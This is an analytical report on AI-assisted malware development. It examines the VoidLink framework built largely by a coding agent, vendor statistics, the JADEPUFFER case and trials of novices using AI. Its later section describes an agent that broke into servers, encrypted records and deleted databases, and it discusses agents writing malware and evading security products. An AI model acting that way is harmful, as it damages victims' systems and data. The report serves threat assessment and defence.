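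None of the tests that OpenAI describes or that Anthropic names in these cards requires a model to build a large malicious program from a description. Someone may still have run such a test. OpenAI's card gives few details of Irregular's scenarios, some of which may require a lot of code, and Google and government institutes do their own testing. Hortea and colleagues also mention two academic systems that generate complete malicious programs in several stages, but don't say how large those programs are.

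Developers choose tests based on the risks that worry them most. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on program length. A model that can write large malware using known methods might meet neither, even if it saves the user months of work.

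A direct test would also have to produce a large piece of working malware, which the testers would need to keep secure. The security company Check Point came closest to such a test when it tried to repeat part of VoidLink's development while investigating it.

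## What does VoidLink, the best documented large case, show?

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux servers, especially those rented from cloud providers. Its core is an implant, a program that hides on a victim's computer and receives commands from the attackers' server. Attackers can add plugins to the implant for tasks such as stealing passwords or deleting logs, and they control the whole framework through a web page. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) attributes the framework to a coding agent, probably directed by one person, and reports that the code exceeded 88,000 lines after a week, which is nearly as long as Carlini's C compiler. There is good evidence that a model wrote most of VoidLink, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it did so and how little help it had.

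### How the model's role came to light

Check Point's researchers found the first samples in December 2025. Many still contained debugging information that programmers normally remove before release, which suggested that the framework was unfinished. Check Point Research's first analysis, *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026), credited the framework to several highly expert developers and did not mention AI.

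Three days later, another security company, Sysdig, put the probability that AI had helped at 70% to 80% in its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026). Sysdig could examine only the malware itself. As evidence of AI use, it cited debugging messages that had the same format everywhere, components that shared one version number, and template text containing the name "John Doe", a common placeholder in models' training data. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentages. It thought a skilled developer had probably used AI for routine code while supplying the design and the security knowledge.

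Check Point soon had more direct evidence because the developer made a mistake. The developer had used TRAE, a code editor from the Chinese company ByteDance with a built-in agent. TRAE automatically saves some of the user's instructions in helper files, and the developer seems to have copied these files and the source code to a server folder that anyone on the internet could open. Check Point also recovered plans, design documents, coding rules and test reports, many of them in the thorough, uniform style of a language model.

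The source code matched the coding rules so closely that the researchers had little doubt it was written to follow those rules. A disciplined human team might have followed them just as closely, so the match alone doesn't show that a model wrote the code. The helper files and the speed of the work are better evidence that a model wrote it, and two later analyses of the code also suggest this.

Downing's *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, examines one implant. Its startup steps are numbered up to 8, but there is no step 7 and two different steps are numbered 5. Downing takes this as a sign that a model wrote the code in separate sessions and that nobody reviewed it closely. The finding is only partly independent of Check Point's work. Check Point had already listed the same file among its samples, and it had announced that a model wrote VoidLink by 9 February, the date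 Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* gives for Downing's analysis.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* draws on a separate leak that contained the source code of VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from the computer's owner. Comments in the code explain trivial steps as a tutorial would, and some passages compare alternative approaches as a model does when reasoning through a problem. This evidence is the strongest support for Check Point's account because it comes from different files.

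In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described AI's role in VoidLink as invisible until the leak. Sysdig's estimate shows that this is overstated. But if Check Point is right about how the work was divided between human and model, Sysdig greatly underestimated the model's share.

### Was it written in a week?

The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. A test report dated 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines, and by then somebody had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The claim that VoidLink took a week to build is based on these two dates.

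The line count appears to come from the test report, which the model probably wrote, as it did many of the other documents. Check Point Research had the source code but doesn't describe doing its own count or say whether the total includes tests. Some of the code may do the same job twice. The company's first analysis lists 35 plugins, including four pairs with almost identical functions and a test plugin that does nothing. Another plugin could not work because of the kind of integration fault that a compiler doesn't catch. It had been compiled for Mac computers, but VoidLink runs on Linux.

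A model can write that much text in a week. At ten tokens a line, 88,000 lines come to 880,000 tokens, which takes about five hours at 50 tokens a second. But Carlini's agents wrote about 140 tokens for every one they kept, and at that ratio a single agent would have needed about four weeks to write VoidLink. The developer may have run several agents at once or used a faster model, or the agent may have tested its work far less than Carlini's agents did. Some of the code may also have existed before 27 November.

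There is some evidence for this last possibility. The instructions that TRAE saved refer to an existing codebase and to a file of design ideas for the attackers' server. Check Point Research describes the codebase as minimal and believes the agent later rewrote it completely, but does not say how large the codebase was.

In a report dated 10 February, Cisco's security research group, Talos, described several VoidLink victims between September 2025 and January 2026. The earliest of these attacks came two months before the project supposedly began, which suggests that VoidLink is older than it seemed. Talos believes the attackers were using version 1.0 and that the leaked plans are for version 2.0.

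If Talos is right, the developer already had a working version in November, knew which parts of its design had succeeded, and may have been able to compare the new program with it. The agents that rewrote Bun had a similar advantage. A version that had already infected victims is hard to reconcile with a "minimal" codebase, unless version 1.0 was small or the developer gave the agent only part of it. It is also unclear how much of version 1.0 a model had written.

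Elastic's leak contains at least four generations of the rootkit, which also suggests a fairly long history. But Elastic doesn't date them, so some or all may be later than November.

Development also continued after 4 December. Check Point's researchers watched the framework gain components over the following weeks, so their January description does not apply to the early working version produced in the first week. The framework took up to seven weeks to become mostly complete, and a feature that would let infected computers pass messages to one another was still unfinished in January.

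Later summaries leave out most of these qualifications. In January, Check Point said VoidLink was "likely" the work of a single individual. By July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) had dropped the "likely" and stated that one developer had produced an 88,000-line framework in under a week.

### The 30-week plan

This one week compares with 30 weeks in the leaked plans. According to the March digest, VoidLink would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, which would make the developer and agent 30 times as fast as the teams.

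But the three teams never existed, and the model wrote the schedule. No programmer timed the work or, as far as the published evidence shows, estimated it. The schedule's length also varies, from 20 weeks in the earliest planning document to more than 30 in the full set. S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a summary by a South Korean security company, gives the projected time as 20 to 30 weeks. Check Point doesn't say how many people the teams were supposed to have, so we can't tell how much work the schedule represents.

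The comparison is also between the full plan and an early version of the framework. Just under seven weeks passed between 27 November and Check Point's first report on 13 January. Measured over that period, the work went about four times as fast as the 30-week plan, and the framework was still not quite finished.

Cisco Talos is more cautious. It refers to a development time of around two months and thinks a small team would have found that hard to achieve without AI. This is also an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it does not depend on the model's schedule. The developer very probably saved a lot of time, though how much is unknown.

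### Did it work?

A submission to VirusTotal shows that the program compiled, but not that it met its specification. The test report of 4 December is better evidence that it worked. But if the model wrote that report, it was grading its own work, and Cuadron and Gupta found models unreliable at that.

The evidence from later versions is stronger. By mid-January, Check Point Research had found a working control server and web page, and most other components seemed close to completion. Check Point had seen no real infections. Downing called the implant fully functional and "not a proof of concept", but much of the evidence in that analysis is decompiled code (source code reconstructed from the finished program), which shows what a program is written to do more clearly than how reliably it does it.

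The victims Talos found are the best evidence that VoidLink worked on other people's computers, the hardest of the five levels of "working". Talos also found that operators had installed the implant and used it to hide their activity. But Talos thinks these attacks used version 1.0, and the evidence that an agent developed VoidLink rapidly concerns a different version.

Talos calls VoidLink a "near-production-ready proof of concept". It cannot rule out that the attacks were red-team exercises, in which an organisation hires people to test its defences by attacking it. That would change how much harm VoidLink did, but the malware would still have had to work.

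The leak Elastic analysed shows that somebody tested the rootkit on real systems, because it includes versions compiled for particular Linux releases, from CentOS 7 (2014) to Ubuntu 22.04 (2022). Elastic also infers attacks on actual targets from two internet addresses in the usage examples, which is doubtful because Sysdig and Downing both identify one of those addresses as VoidLink's own control server. The developer may have been testing on their own machines.

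### Check Point's replication

To check its account, Check Point tried to repeat part of the work by giving the leaked specifications to an agent in TRAE and having it write the framework in the planned stages. The company reports that the agent worked quickly and that its code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

This supports the claim that an agent could have written VoidLink from those documents, but it is weaker evidence that the result would have worked equally well. The specifications set the structure and even the coding style, so any competent programmer who followed them would have produced similar-looking code. Check Point does not report running the two programs side by side, and its published example shows the code after only the second stage. Check Point also doesn't give the length of the code or say how often the researchers had to intervene.

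The replication also started from a detailed specification, which probably made the coding easier, as it did for the largest model in Hortea and colleagues' tests. The replication therefore shows little about how hard that specification was to produce, or how many attempts it took.

### Who did what?

Check Point Research concludes that a developer working this way can leave almost all of the coding to a model, while still doing the testing and integration and refining the specification. The researchers inferred this partly from their own replication, because they had the files but no record of the developer at work.

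The developer and the model shared the work of writing the specification. The developer supplied goals, design ideas and some existing code, and the model turned these into detailed plans and rules. S2W, however, describes the developer as leading both the planning and the writing of the specifications. The difference may be mostly one of emphasis. The model still seems to have done much of the detailed work that an experienced engineer usually does, though someone had to judge whether the plans were good.

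The model also did some of the testing. Check Point suggests in its summary that it probably tested the malware from end to end, which does not fit well with leaving testing to the developer. Most likely, the agent ran its own tests during each stage and the developer made further checks by hand.

Debugging matters most in judging whether a model can work unattended. The leaked folders contain bug reports and summaries of repairs, so VoidLink did not work the first time. Check Point does not say who found the bugs.

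The leak that Elastic Security Labs analyzed shows that the small component of VoidLink's rootkit that hides network connections went through ten versions. The developer had abandoned an earlier method after it made the operating system unstable. Elastic thinks the operator ran each version on real systems and reported the errors to the model, which then revised the code. It concludes that VoidLink is "clearly not a pure LLM creation".

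If this is right, the developer was helping with the debugging even if the model made every repair. VoidLink is therefore good evidence that a person can use a model to write a large malicious program while typing little of the code, but not that such a program can be written without human debugging. The agent probably received some help from the developer, though the leaks don't establish that it would have failed without it.

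VoidLink's modular design may also have made its 88,000 lines easier to get working than a compiler of the same length. Its plugins are separate files that the implant loads when an operator needs them, so a fault in one need not affect the others. The three main rootkit variants that Elastic describes are also short, at between 767 and 1,148 lines each. However, the core, the server and the rootkit still had to work together.

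### How skilled was the developer?

Check Point first inferred the developers' expertise from the quality of the code and the number of programming languages. That inference became much weaker once it emerged that a model had written nearly all of the code, because both could have come from the model. In the March digest, Check Point Research still credits the developer with "deep security knowledge", and now also with directing the agent in a disciplined way.

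Sysdig and Elastic Security Labs both examined code from the rootkit and drew different conclusions from its Chinese comments. Sysdig found the comments technically precise and took them as a sign of a human expert. Elastic thought an experienced programmer would never have written such elementary explanations, and attributed them to a model. Elastic suggests that someone who understood the concepts but could not write this kind of code alone might now produce a working rootkit with a model's help.

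The developer must at least have known what to ask for and how to tell whether the result worked. The choice of features suggests that the developer probably also had some experience attacking computer systems. Talos believes with medium confidence that the group using VoidLink has been active since 2019. Its members had access to some of VoidLink's source code, so the developer may have worked closely with them or been one of them.

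This also makes it less certain that only one person was involved. The developer could have had help even though the three teams were fictional, and Talos considers it unclear how separate VoidLink's developers were from its users. If several people tested it, the human effort could have been much larger than one person's week of work.

### What the files leave out

Check Point did not recover the full history of the developer's conversations with the agent, so nobody can say how many hours the developer worked, how many tokens the agent used, or which lines a person edited by hand. Check Point also does not name the model, so we can't compare VoidLink directly with the benchmark results for particular models. Any model that was available in November 2025 is now well behind the best.

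The number of failed attempts is also unknown. The ten versions of one rootkit component suggest that some parts took many tries, but most of the framework has no such record. We also have no record of other people who tried to build something similar and gave up. VoidLink shows that a project like this can succeed, but we can't estimate how often from one case.

### Later cases

Check Point presented VoidLink as a break from earlier AI-written malware, which had come mostly from inexperienced groups such as FunkSec or had copied existing open-source tools. Several other cases have appeared since, but the published accounts contain much less information about the programs' size or development.

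The clearest other case is very small. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a single script that the security company Huntress recovered from an attack on 3 June. It collected information about the users and computers on a company's network. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed, and its code still contained a placeholder server name. The script worked, but it is closer in scale to the PowerShell samples that Pianese and colleagues tested than to VoidLink.

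SC Media's *Armored Likho APT leverages AI-generated malware and BusySnake Stealer* (2026) relays a report by the security company Kaspersky about a group that used AI to write the programs for the first stage of its attacks. Using AI let the group vary these programs quickly. The article doesn't give the programs' sizes, and making frequent changes to a small program is a different skill from building a large one.

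EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, may be a closer comparison. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that researchers were highly confident that AI had generated the software behind it. The service has many connected parts, so it could be fairly large, but Check Point gives no line count or development time. The software also runs on servers its operators choose, so it doesn't have to work on a stranger's computer.

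All the operations in that digest were discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies. VoidLink's development files also became public only because somebody left a folder open. A more careful developer could have built a program of the same size without leaving a comparable record.

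## How much AI-written malware reaches real targets?

A single case like VoidLink can't show how common AI-written malware is or how often it reaches a victim. Two security companies have studied large collections of files. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced 405 AI-linked samples and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files with signs of AI use and describes AI as a routine part of attackers' work. The companies counted different things, so their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. Neither result measures how often AI-written malware succeeds.

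### Why 3% is not a success rate

Unit 42 took its samples from malware repositories, published research and its own analysis system. It then searched customers' security records for each sample's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Twelve samples, or 3%, had been on customers' computers. Customers' security products had sent in between 15 and 20 of the samples for analysis.

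Many of the 405 samples were never meant to attack anyone. The largest group was code that people had published to demonstrate a technique. Some of it demanded ransom payments to an address from which nobody could collect the money. Other samples came from organisations testing their own defences. Demonstrations can easily be mistaken for real attacks. For example, Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* explains that the AI-powered ransomware PromptLocker turned out to be a New York University prototype.

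Another group used AI only as bait, a very common tactic. Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services in 2026, about half of them fake ChatGPT applications.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many samples were demonstrations, tests or bait, so nobody can recalculate the percentage without them. If there were 300, and all 12 of the files on customers' computers were among the other 105 samples, the rate would be 11% instead of 3%.

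But some of those 12 files don't belong in a count of AI-written malware either. Seven are versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which several researchers believe a model partly wrote. The evidence of AI authorship is much weaker for the other five. The most widespread of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 classes it as a "trojanized AI application" but offers no evidence that a model wrote it. Another file is in the collection only because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

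The data is also old. Unit 42 published its analysis in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so the 12 cannot include any file that first appeared later. This excludes VoidLink, which Check Point found in December 2025, and everything attackers have written with the much stronger models of 2026.

The records also cover only one company's customers, all of whom had bought protection. Organisations with weaker defences may suffer more attacks, but Unit 42 can't see them. The search also matched files by hash, which changes if even one character of the file changes, so it would miss any program that an attacker altered before using it. Models make such changes easy, so the search probably misses AI-written malware more often than ordinary malware.

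Most importantly, Unit 42 gives no equivalent figure for ordinary malware. Repositories hold huge numbers of files that never reach a given company's customers. If 3% of ordinary samples also turned up on customers' computers, AI-written malware would be just as likely to reach them as other malware.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that AI-written malware was rare on these customers' computers in the first half of 2025. All 12 files also set off alerts, and Unit 42 reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. That is only limited reassurance, because the test mostly covered files that somebody had already caught. Malware that nobody has detected is unlikely to be in a collection of known samples.

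### What Arctic Wolf counted

Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories using YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to find particular text or structures in files. The rules matched signs of AI use, such as emoji in code or comments that took up more space than the code. The 22,331 matching files date from February 2025 to February 2026, so the collection is much more recent than Unit 42's customer records.

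Not all of these files are AI-written malware. Two rules that check only for emoji account for 39% of the matches, and people sometimes put emoji in code too. Another 15% come from rules for malware that contacts a model while running or contains a key for doing so, but a person may have written that malware.

Arctic Wolf examined 92 files by hand, 0.4% of the total. All were scripts, and the researchers chose them for variety and unusual features instead of at random. This was a sensible way to learn what kinds of malware the collection contained, but the proportions among the 92 can't be applied to the rest.

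When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% (about 8,700) had no detections from signature-based antivirus products. Only 16% had 40 or more detections. Arctic Wolf takes the 39% as a sign that much of the code is new or designed to avoid detection. New code would have this effect because these products compare files with known malware.

Some of the undetected files may also be harmless. People upload harmless files to malware repositories too, and a rule that searches for emoji would match them as readily as malicious ones. Arctic Wolf doesn't explain how it confirmed that the undetected files were malicious. Even a malicious file with no detections might not get past a modern security product, because many products also monitor what a program does when it runs. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, its own product blocked most of the samples before they could run.

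Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known attackers or targeted attacks. Some of the other files may also have been used, so the 1.4% is not a success rate, and neither is Unit 42's 3%. Attribution is hard even for ordinary malware, and Arctic Wolf points out that AI makes it harder, because code from the same model looks similar whether a government or a beginner asked for it.

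The monthly count did not grow steadily. Arctic Wolf counted 155 files in February 2025 and 1,441 in March, a jump it connects with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January. But the count starts after the release, so there is no earlier period to compare it with, and February may be incomplete. The average was about 1,870 files a month from March to August and about 1,760 from September to February. Either attackers' use of AI levelled off, or their code became harder to recognise. The second is plausible because both the models and their users were changing quickly.

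### More attempts or more successes?

The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

successful attacks = programs written × share that reach a target × share of those that work there

Suppose attackers write 1,000 programs a year, 3% reach a target and a tenth of those work. That makes three successful attacks. If AI raises the number of programs to 5,000 and nothing else changes, there will be 15. If the additional programs are so poor that the share reaching a target falls to 1%, there will still be five. The success rate would have dropped by two-thirds, but there would be more victims than before. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 3%, which here only serves as an example.)

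SecurityWeek titled its article on Unit 42's results *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. The results fit that interpretation but can't confirm it, because Unit 42 has no success rate for ordinary malware or for an earlier period. Arctic Wolf argues that AI helps more people turn an idea into a working program, which would raise the number of successes as well as attempts. Arctic Wolf's results fit this view too, but it counted files rather than victims.

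Telling the two possibilities apart would require tracking AI-written and ordinary malware through the same customers' records over the same period, which neither company did.

Other sources mostly support a modest effect so far. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at developing malware in late 2025. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) concludes that AI mostly added to existing methods in the first half of 2026. Five of the ten malware families submitted most often, including AsyncRAT and Cobalt Strike, had also been in the top ten a year earlier. If AI-written programs had replaced older ones on a large scale, the list would probably have changed more. However, a ranking of families would miss scripts that an attacker uses only once, which are among the easiest things to write with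 a model.

The 84% in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) and the 3% figure could both be true, because 84% is a share of attacks and 3% is a share of files. An attack may also count as "linked to AI" if a model wrote a deceptive email and none of the code.

Unit 42 argues that attackers have learned to create malware with AI but not to get it past good defences. At least one group is working on evasion. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against security products. Sophos, a security company, linked the attacker to ransomware.

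### How to tell that a model wrote it

Both collections depend on someone recognising a model's involvement, usually from the style of the code. Typical signs are emoji, numbered steps and long comments that explain simple operations. A careful author can delete these, so a count that relies on them will overrepresent careless authors. This bias affects Arctic Wolf's conclusion that most AI-assisted malware comes from unknown or less skilled people. They may write most of it, but they are also the most likely to leave the signs in.

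Large programs are harder to recognise as AI-written than small ones. Developers often write them in languages that need a compiler, and the compiler discards the comments. Check Point first examined VoidLink as compiled samples and credited it to human experts. A count based on style will therefore tend to find short scripts and miss large programs, which matter most for judging how much a model can write. Neither collection reports the size of its programs.

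The same signs can also lead analysts to mistake human-written malware for AI-written malware, because models learned their habits from code that people wrote. Kaspersky's analysis of the Armored Likho group called verbose comments and emoji "highly uncharacteristic of human-developed malware". Security Affairs' *AI-Generated Malware Powers New Armored Likho APT Campaign* quotes this but also claims that the style has no precedent in human-written malware, which is harder to defend. Unit 42 takes seven versions of FunkSec in six days as a sign of AI help, but a programmer making small changes can easily produce that many.

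Signs other than style have similar weaknesses. Lawfare reports on SilkParasite, a group it considers professional spies. The security company Bitdefender found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys in the group's malware. It also found that two of the group's programs had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages. Either a model or a person could have translated one program into the other. If Bitdefender is right, though, skilled groups are also using AI to do laborious work faster.

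Arctic Wolf found a similar mixture in NyxStealer, a password-stealing program that its developers sell to other criminals. The code has signs of AI, but it went through six generations, and Arctic Wolf credits the later improvements to deliberate human work. "AI-written" is often a matter of degree, and a rule that detects one AI-style comment doesn't show whether a model wrote 5% of a program or all of it.

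Records of the attacker's sessions with a model are much better evidence than code style. Trend Micro obtained such records for a botnet, a group of infected computers that one attacker controls. They show that the attacker told an AI in Russian what to do and never typed commands into the botnet's control program. The AI then checked which computers were online and looked through their files. The records leave little doubt that the AI helped run the botnet, but running malware is a different task from writing it.

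The companies that count AI-written malware also sell protection against it, so they have reason to present it as a serious threat and to show that their products stop it. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf both conclude both things. Those conclusions could still be correct, but outsiders can't check the customer records behind Unit 42's percentage, and Arctic Wolf doesn't give an exact figure for how many samples its product blocked.

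### A script in a conventional attack

Individual attacks show more clearly what the model and the attacker each did. The script that Huntress recovered after the 3 June attack reached a real target, but Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* shows that the script was only a small part of the operation.

The attacker logged in to a company server with stolen credentials and ran the script within minutes to map the network. About half an hour later, they started a legitimate file-transfer program that criminals often use to steal data, and then used an existing tool to look for more. A model wrote one of the three programs that Huntress describes. The attacker chose the target, obtained the credentials and decided what to do next. Huntress concludes that AI wasn't "changing the game" in this attack.

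The script fits in one file, but Huntress doesn't give its length. Some of its code was unnecessary. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server, where Huntress thinks a person would have chosen one or two. It produced a neatly formatted web page summarising the results, which the attacker probably hadn't asked for.

Huntress thinks this exact script had never existed before the attack and will probably never exist again. A search by hash would miss a script like this, because it could not have been in a repository beforehand.

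### Parts of a program

In a 30 July review of threats in the Middle East, Turkey and Africa, Kaspersky (2026) considers models capable of writing substantial portions of a malicious program, up to whole working modules. Its examples are FunkSec and the RevengeHotels campaign, in which attackers used models to write parts of the code that infected computers and downloaded further malware.

Kaspersky doesn't give the size of the code in either example or say what share of it a model wrote. People presumably wrote the rest and put the parts together, but the review doesn't describe their work. The review covers the first half of 2026, but the RevengeHotels campaign took place in 2025 and Unit 42 dates its FunkSec samples to January of that year, so these examples are little evidence of what attackers can do with current models.

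### An agent that carried out a ransomware attack

The most autonomous of these attacks took place in late June 2026. Michael Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that an agent broke into one server, used it to attack another, encrypted 1,342 configuration records there and left a ransom note. The agent also deleted whole databases. Clark's employer, Sysdig, calls this the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model.

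The agent wrote more than 600 short pieces of code during the attack. In the best documented example, it created an administrator account and then failed to log in. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, corrected the likely cause and created the account again. The next login worked. The repair was specific to the fault, whereas a fixed script could have simply retried the login, and a person would have needed longer to diagnose the fault and write the code.

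If all 600 pieces were 15 lines long, they would total about 9,000 lines, or a tenth of VoidLink. But the agent sent them separately, one after another, and most didn't have to work together as the parts of a large program do. The agent could also check each piece immediately, because a login either succeeds or fails. This kind of feedback has helped agents most in ordinary software.

The agent made one serious mistake that produced no error message, because the encryption itself worked. It generated an encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying, though a copy of the key might survive in the attacker's own logs, which Sysdig can't see. The attack succeeded at destruction but was badly made for extortion, because victims have little reason to pay criminals who can't restore their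 data.

"End to end" also needs qualification. According to Clark in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had a password for the second server that it hadn't found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. Nobody outside the operation knows what instructions the agent received. There is good evidence that no person wrote or repaired the code during the attack, but people did much of the preparation.

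The first server may have been a decoy. Clark doesn't call it one, but he mentions text planted for the agent to read and files the agent saved inside a "jail", a sealed-off part of a computer. A decoy would explain why Sysdig could record the attack in such detail. Clark describes the second server as a victim's production system, so the attack reached a real target. At the time, Sysdig had not seen the same operation used against anyone else.

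The attacker returned to the first server in July with compiled ransomware, which is closer to a conventional program. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that it targets about 180 file types, including the stored weights of AI models. An agent's use of this ransomware is not evidence that a model wrote it, because an agent can run a program from any source.

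## Can people without programming skill now produce working malware?

The two best-known claims that AI lets people produce malware they could not have written themselves also involve ransomware. Both date from 2025 and hold up fairly well, although at least one of the malware authors knew more about programming than the headlines suggested. There seems to be no published case of an unskilled person producing anything on the scale of VoidLink, whose developer was probably quite capable.

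"Unskilled" can mean several things. Someone who can't write code may still know how the systems under attack work, or how to check whether a program works. Researchers who call a malware writer unskilled don't always say which of these abilities the person lacked.

### Two authors who relied on a model

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller in the UK who had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller used Claude to develop several packages, priced from $400 to $1,200, and added more advanced features in stages. Anthropic thinks the seller could not have written the encryption, or the parts that depend on the inner workings of Windows, without Claude. The seller also seemed unable to fix problems alone.

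Anthropic presumably reached this view from the seller's conversations with Claude, which are better evidence than the style of the finished code. But a person who asks a model to write everything may only be saving time. The same report also applies the label "no-code malware" to a Russian-speaking developer who left most of the coding to Claude but had strong knowledge of how Windows works.

Anthropic gives more detail about North Korean workers who use false identities to get remote programming jobs than about the ransomware seller. Its simulated examples of the workers' questions include one about how to check whether a programming language was installed, which suggests very little skill. It gives no such examples for the seller, so outsiders cannot check its judgement of the seller's skill.

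These workers apparently could not write or debug code alone, yet their work satisfied their employers. They were writing ordinary software, mostly the visible parts of websites. Their employers set the tasks and reviewed the code, so other people did much of the specifying and testing. A malware author working alone can't rely on that help.

Anthropic analysed the seller's ransomware and calls it capable, but doesn't name any victims or say whether anyone bought the program or how long the code was.

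FunkSec's ransomware did reach real targets. Check Point's *FunkSec* (2025) describes a group that claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. It judges the group inexperienced. One member asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data. Another posted screenshots that revealed their location in Algeria, and left them up after an associate pointed this out. The ransomware repeats steps that such programs normally perform once, and calls its main encryption routine in five places. The comments in the group's code are in perfect English, although its members otherwise write very basic English.

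These signs concern different people and different skills. The member who asked about leaked data mainly promoted the group, and there is no evidence that they wrote the ransomware. Revealing a location is a failure of secrecy, and VoidLink's developer made a similar mistake. The repetition in the code may come from the model, since Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code is much more verbose than human-written code.

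The best evidence of how skilled FunkSec's author was is what the author told Check Point. Sergey Shykevich, who leads the company's threat intelligence, told the business publication Raconteur that the author claimed to be "a developer and not a coder". Shykevich takes this to mean someone who understands how programming works and knows what they want, but relies on AI and other people to produce the malware. The author was therefore probably inexperienced, but had some technical understanding and some human help.

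Shykevich says that the ransomware works and that many of the victims are real, though the group may have claimed attacks it did not carry out. Unit 42 dates seven variants to 1–6 January 2025, and its list of files contains an eighth. This suggests that the author could keep changing the program without breaking it, which is harder than getting one good draft from a model. Neither company says how much changed between variants.

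### Programs that failed

Some malware writers did much worse. Arctic Wolf found programs that fail with a Python error at startup, before any malicious code runs, because they try to load a component that does not exist. Many of them treat a well-known Windows hacking tool as if it were a Python library.

Another program in the collection, deepseek_rootkit, can spread to poorly protected servers and use them to mine cryptocurrency, but bugs prevent it from hiding malware as a rootkit should.

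The missing component is much easier to notice than the failed rootkit, because anyone who runs the program gets an error message and can give it to a model without understanding it. The rootkit's author would see a program that starts, spreads and makes money, and would find the fault only by knowing what successful hiding looks like and testing for it. An author who left the design to a model may not know there is anything to test, especially if the filename and comments describe a feature as though it worked.

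Agents that run their own code should remove most faults like the missing component, because running the code produces an error and the agent can try another approach. They will find a fault like the rootkit's only if somebody asks for the right test or the agent runs it unprompted. The agent in the JADEPUFFER attack, for example, never detected that it had failed to save the encryption key. An agent also can't correct a mistaken request. It may build the wrong behaviour exactly as the author asked, and every test will pass.

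Arctic Wolf interprets the broken programs as a stage in learning, in which people revise their requests until the code works. This is plausible, but the company collected files and did not follow the people who made them, some of whom may have given up. It calls the broken programs a small subset but gives no number. The failure rate among beginners could be higher than the collection suggests, because people have little reason to share a program that won't start.

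Quality also varied between groups of malware writers, which Arctic Wolf identified by the language of their comments and other text. Russian-language programs were consistently the most mature. English-language ones ranged from working password stealers to programs that could never run, and Portuguese-language ones included what Arctic Wolf calls "wish-fulfillment" malware. DeepSeek's model was popular across the collection, so access to a good model probably doesn't explain all of the variation. The writers' own skill probably explains some of it.

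### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials give clearer evidence because they compare people doing the same task with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The researchers randomly divided 157 people into two roughly equal groups and gave one group access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack exercises, each a series of linked steps.

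Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Among those who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and the technical group was 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences could be due to chance. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, so an 18-point difference would be about seven people.

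AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but helped less with the later steps. Half of the people who used the models had at least one request refused.

These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

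This is strong evidence that the exercises no longer require an expert. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers operated the agent themselves and already knew the exercises. The people in the trial had also used older models, and had used them as chatbots rather than as agents that could run commands, so the improvement may come as much from the agent as from the newer models.

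In another trial, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026, *Decompiling the Synergy*) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two compiled programs did, one with a model's help and one without. The model roughly doubled the novices' comprehension rate, bringing it level with the experts'. The experts hardly improved, and the model's false claims about security flaws sometimes set them back.

That kind of help could let a beginner check more of what a model has written. But the novices had some relevant experience, because Basque and colleagues looked for people who had already used models for this kind of work, including students who had studied malware analysis. The model's help also got worse when the code was large or unfamiliar, which is when a novice would need it most.

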